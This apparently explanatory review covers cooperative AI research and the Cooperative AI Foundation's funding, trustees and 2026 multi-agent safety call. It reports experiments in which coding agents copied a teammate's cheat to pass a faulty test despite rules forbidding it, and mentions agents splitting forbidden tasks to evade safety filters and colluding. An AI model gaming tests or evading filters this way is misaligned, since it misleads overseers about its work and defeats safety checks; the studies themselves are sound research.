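Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games and 51,906 trials. The models had similar strategic skill and ability to coordinate, but in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play the game once. A model's cooperation could be predicted better from which company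 built it than from its size, reasoning ability or generation.

Cooperation also changed sharply between model generations. It fell from 50.3% to 1.5% between OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% between Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. The OpenAI comparison covers small models, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Models with similar overall rates could behave differently in the final round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds.

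These results support half of the comment's forecast. Strategic ability alone doesn't make a model cooperative, and a user who upgrades may get a less cooperative one. But the forecast was about by-products of other AI research, and Affonso's results give no evidence that a separate research programme made some models more cooperative. Ordinary alignment training could have done so. The study compares finished models, so it can't show which part of their training made the difference.

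Models can fail to cooperate even when they lose nothing by helping. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten copies of a model in a group and told them to maximise the group's revenue. Each copy had tasks that required information held by the others. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as a perfectly cooperative group, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%. When the researchers made all sharing automatic, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the work but often didn't pass on what others needed. A small bonus for sharing helped models that had this problem. The experiment shows that an instruction to cooperate isn't always enough, but it doesn't test mixed motives, because sharing never put a copy at a disadvantage. Eight models are also too few to rule out a link between ability and cooperation.

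### How harmful norms spread

Vaid's experiments show that the ability to read a group's norms, which Hadfield stressed, can also spread bad behaviour. In 17 preregistered experiments, 20,111 agents wrote code for problems in which one of the tests was wrong. Correct code would fail that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the faulty test.

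Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record included a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. The written rule was the same in both cases, so the agents had followed what their group appeared to accept.

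Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated anyway. Honest code always failed the faulty test, and this result suggests that agents learned from the record how to pass it, even when the cheat was marked as rejected. But agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted.

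Cheating also spread without any marks of approval. Vaid placed one cheating agent in networks of 256, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the networks moved on to a second problem, though, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

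Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem. Other OpenAI models also copied accepted cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. So not all language models have this weakness, though the comparison does not show why Claude behaved differently.

The results also bear on the argument of Dafoe and colleagues that conventions are easier to shape early. When an honest agent warned the team about a cheat that nobody had yet accepted, 20% of agents went on to cheat, compared with 82% when the check had already accepted the cheat. A note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then.

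## The Cooperative AI Foundation, from announcement to funder

When the comment appeared, several of its authors were already setting up the foundation it announced. An early web page of the Cooperative AI Foundation describes "a forthcoming charitable entity" with a prospective board and an initial commitment of $15 million. The money came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* (2025). In a short statement on the foundation's page, the donor said it supports research on how to improve future generations' quality of life, but did not explain why it had chosen cooperation over other ways of helping them.

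The comment therefore publicised the foundation but did not bring in its founding money, which the donor had already committed. The 2020 paper and workshop may have helped to persuade the donor, though neither appears in the donor's statement. Dafoe and Hadfield became trustees of the foundation on 30 June 2021, eight weeks after the comment was published, and the foundation registered as a charity on 12 December 2022, according to OpenCharities' *Cooperative Ai Foundation*, a listing of official charity data.

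The comment may well have recruited researchers, since it introduced the foundation to readers of *Nature*, but there are no published figures on how many grant applicants or students first heard of the field that way. The first board came from people already involved. Dafoe, Hadfield and Horvitz had written the comment, and Dario Amodei had helped to organise the 2020 workshop. The fifth prospective trustee was Ruairi Donnelly.

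### The trustees and their employers

The board changed a good deal in 2025. Amodei resigned on 1 March. In mid-May Dafoe handed the chair to Hadfield but remained a trustee, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, joined. On 6 June Donnelly resigned and Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, joined. These dates come from the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024). Graepel joined on 2 October. In May 2026 OpenCharities listed Hadfield, Dafoe, Tang, Clifton and Graepel as the trustees. Horvitz was no longer among them, although the foundation's website still listed him.

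Three of these five trustees work for the main donor or for a company that builds the systems under study. Clifton works for the donor, and Dafoe and Graepel work at Google DeepMind. Three of the seven advisers named by the Cooperative AI Foundation work there too: Joel Leibo, Edward Hughes and Natasha Jaques, who also teaches at the University of Washington.

These ties matter because the trustees take the final decision on any grant above £50,000. The Charity Commission's entry for the charity, *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, lists a policy on trustees' conflicts of interest but does not reproduce it. A separate rule, published in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025*, allows advisers, affiliates and contractors to apply for grants, with outside reviewers playing an important role in judging their proposals. The 2024 accounts report no transactions with related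 parties and no pay for trustees. This is reassuring about money reaching the trustees themselves, but it doesn't show what Dafoe or Graepel would do when a decision affected their employer.

### What the foundation looks for

The foundation chooses work by its importance, neglectedness and tractability, three criteria common among philanthropic organisations. A project is important if it is likely to make advanced AI more cooperative for the benefit of all, a narrower standard than importance within the researcher's own discipline. It is neglected if nobody else would soon do it anyway. A grant to one of several laboratories already working on the same problem therefore changes little. A project is tractable if the research is likely to make progress. The foundation looks for improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer, and also applies its policy of differential progress.

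Under these tests, the foundation's 2025 call for proposals generally excluded work on aligning one AI system with one person. The foundation was also much less likely to value research on agents with a pure common interest, because it believes the most important failures occur when agents have different objectives. Research on building better Hanabi players would therefore struggle to win a grant, although Hanabi was one of the comment's own examples. The call also lists coordination between autonomous vehicles as an example of an application that is too narrow, so Larson's driver waiting for a parking space is a better example of the problem than of the work the foundation wants to fund.

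In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation deliberately kept its scope broad. It received about 350 applications and funded three, for a total of £657,000. According to its *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, the awards used less than half of the year's grant budget, and a large majority of applications were out of scope. The foundation blamed its own failure to explain what cooperative AI is.

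This is telling evidence on whether naming the field would bring scattered researchers together, as hoped. Three years after the comment, the name attracted many researchers who did not share the foundation's understanding of the term. The foundation lacked suitable proposals rather than money.

For 2025 the foundation listed specific research areas and asked for a two-page outline first, so that reviewers could help the best applicants improve their plans. It gave priority to measuring the capabilities AI systems need to cooperate and their propensity to use them. It also moved recommendations from a committee of outside researchers to its own staff, because the outsiders had other priorities and changed from round to round. That should make decisions more consistent, though it leaves them to fewer people. The advisers could still make independent recommendations.

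### Where the money went

The first major grant, of $500,000, went to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*, the Center for Emerging Risk Research would give the lab another $3 million. The lab develops game theory suited to advanced AI agents and runs workshops, seminars and a visitor programme. Its head, Vincent Conitzer, helped organise the 2020 workshop and now advises the foundation. Two other current advisers, Jaques and Jakob Foerster of Oxford, have also led projects with foundation funding. Overlap between advisers and grant recipients is hard to avoid in a small field, and it makes the rule about outside reviewers important.

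A list from the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) shows that later grants went to a wider range of work. The University of Bonn received €172,000 to study when learning agents begin to cooperate without their designer intending it. This question bears directly on the comment's forecast about by-products, and the project led to a paper in *PNAS*. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology received $134,175 for a contest at NeurIPS 2023 in which agents had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in mixed-motive situations. The contest drew 672 submissions from 117 teams.

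More recent awards, described by the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025), include 639,830 Swedish kronor to Uppsala University for ways to measure how well AI systems can coerce others. The project is an attempt to make differential progress practical, since people can favour cooperative skills over coercive ones only if they can tell them apart. Harvard University received $213,707 to develop AI that helps human negotiators in humanitarian crises and to test it with people who do that work.

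The Cooperative AI Foundation's accounts record £1.81 million in grants in 2023 and £1.03 million in 2024. Macroscopic Ventures paid it $3.0 million in 2024, as part of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million, which made up nearly all of that year's income of £2.37 million. In its job advertisement *Chief Executive Officer*, the foundation asked for someone who could build a more diverse funding base. It held £2.7 million in reserve at the end of 2024, but a single donor could still decide its long-term future.

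### Students, contests and the problem of measuring results

The foundation also spends money on bringing people into the field. It selected 16 fellows from 150 applications for its first PhD fellowship and fully funded eight of them. For 2026 it chose 14 from 240 applicants, and the highest-ranked could receive up to $40,000 a year for living expenses, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. Fellows in the 2027 round will get no stipends or tuition fees, but will get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, according to the foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*. Summer schools brought together 46 people in California in 2024 and 45 in Toronto in 2026. The Concordia Contest received 878 submissions.

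These figures measure activity. *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) acknowledges that the foundation's work typically takes years to produce measurable results and that many funded projects had not finished. The impact report, covering the foundation's beginnings to the end of 2024, therefore focuses on what the foundation did and why it expected this to help. One of its few measures of effect is that 74% of 2024 summer school participants felt more motivated to pursue a career in the field. Respondents had already chosen to attend, and their motivation may not last.

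A more concrete sign of influence is the foundation's part in drafting the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. According to its accounts, later drafts adopted most of the additions it proposed on multi-agent risks. It is still hard to know what the drafters would have written without the foundation.

### The $10 million call of 2026

On 11 June 2026 the foundation announced its most ambitious funding effort so far, a joint call worth up to $10 million. The partners are Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm Google.org, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and the British research funding agency ARIA. Researchers could ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory work or up to $1 million for larger projects, each lasting one or two years.

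The call is about AI agents that belong to different owners, such as one company's purchasing agent bargaining with another company's sales agent. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* divides the research into four areas:

- **Testbeds.** Researchers would build realistic environments in which many advanced agents interact for long periods, with tools, memory and limited resources.
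- **Agent networks.** Projects would study how abilities and dangers arise in a group. For example, agents might split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, so that no single agent's safety filter detects it.
- **Infrastructure.** This covers identity, reputation and commitment between agents. A reputation means less when its owner can be copied or modified, which is not a problem with human traders.
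- **Oversight and control.** The aim is to detect collusion, trace failures to the agents responsible, and intervene before harm spreads.

The infrastructure area addresses Dafoe and colleagues' concern about conventions that become hard to change. The call is for research that tests and strengthens existing protocols, on the grounds that replacing them is becoming less practical as more developers adopt them. It may therefore soon be too late for a better standard to win easily.

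Schmidt Sciences runs the application process. An award can come from one funder or several, and each can add its own conditions. The announcements don't break down the $10 million, but Google's share appears to come through Google.org rather than Google DeepMind, because the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google Funding Conditions* cover Google.org's money. Recipients of that money must release their code under an open licence within three months, file no patents on the work and follow Google's AI principles. Applicants who refuse can still receive money from Schmidt Sciences, ARIA or the foundation. Google DeepMind, which employs two of the foundation's trustees, is now the foundation's partner in choosing which risks to study.

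The deadline was in August, and the partners expected to announce awards in autumn 2026. As of 16 November, the Cooperative AI Foundation's website listed no recipients.

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), which explains the call, acknowledges that the company spent the past decade making individual models more capable, helpful and safe, and that most safety evaluations still study models in isolation. The 2021 comment made a similar criticism. But the company wants change because of the dangers of many agents interacting, while the comment also stressed what people could gain from better cooperation.

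### From promoting cooperation to preventing failures

The call's exclusions show how far the emphasis has moved. It excludes work that mainly improves agents' general ability to cooperate without a clear safety purpose. It also excludes AI that helps people negotiate, mediate or run democratic institutions, although the comment included this among its three kinds of cooperation. Research on small games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma qualifies only if researchers have a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents.

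Part of this change is that commitment and reputation, which were central to the 2020 paper, now appear in the call as safeguards. The foundation's criterion that research be neglected may explain some of the rest. Companies now have commercial reasons to make their agents work well together, so a charity can add more by studying failures for which no single company is responsible. In the call, the foundation tells applicants to look for such gaps in the market.

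The foundation was aware of the risks from the start, well before 2026. Clifton and a colleague gave a seminar on differential progress in March 2022. In its 2024 strategy, the foundation said it wanted to "control" cooperation rather than "encourage" it, because cooperation between AI systems is sometimes undesirable.

The call also reflects the aims of five partners, and it leaves out some topics because other programmes already support them. The foundation itself has continued to work on human cooperation. It funded the Harvard negotiation project, and its *Blog* covers a 2025 retreat on AI-assisted human cooperation and a 2026 workshop on AI for democracy. The shift is therefore clearest in how the largest sum of money is spent, and much weaker in the rest of the programme.

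Brigit Goebelbecker, the foundation's first chief executive, will help decide what it does next. Goebelbecker came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, and was due to start in October 2026 (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*). According to the job advertisement, the foundation might need to rethink its activities, its research priorities and even its understanding of what cooperative AI means. The foundation plans to revise its research priorities in 2027.
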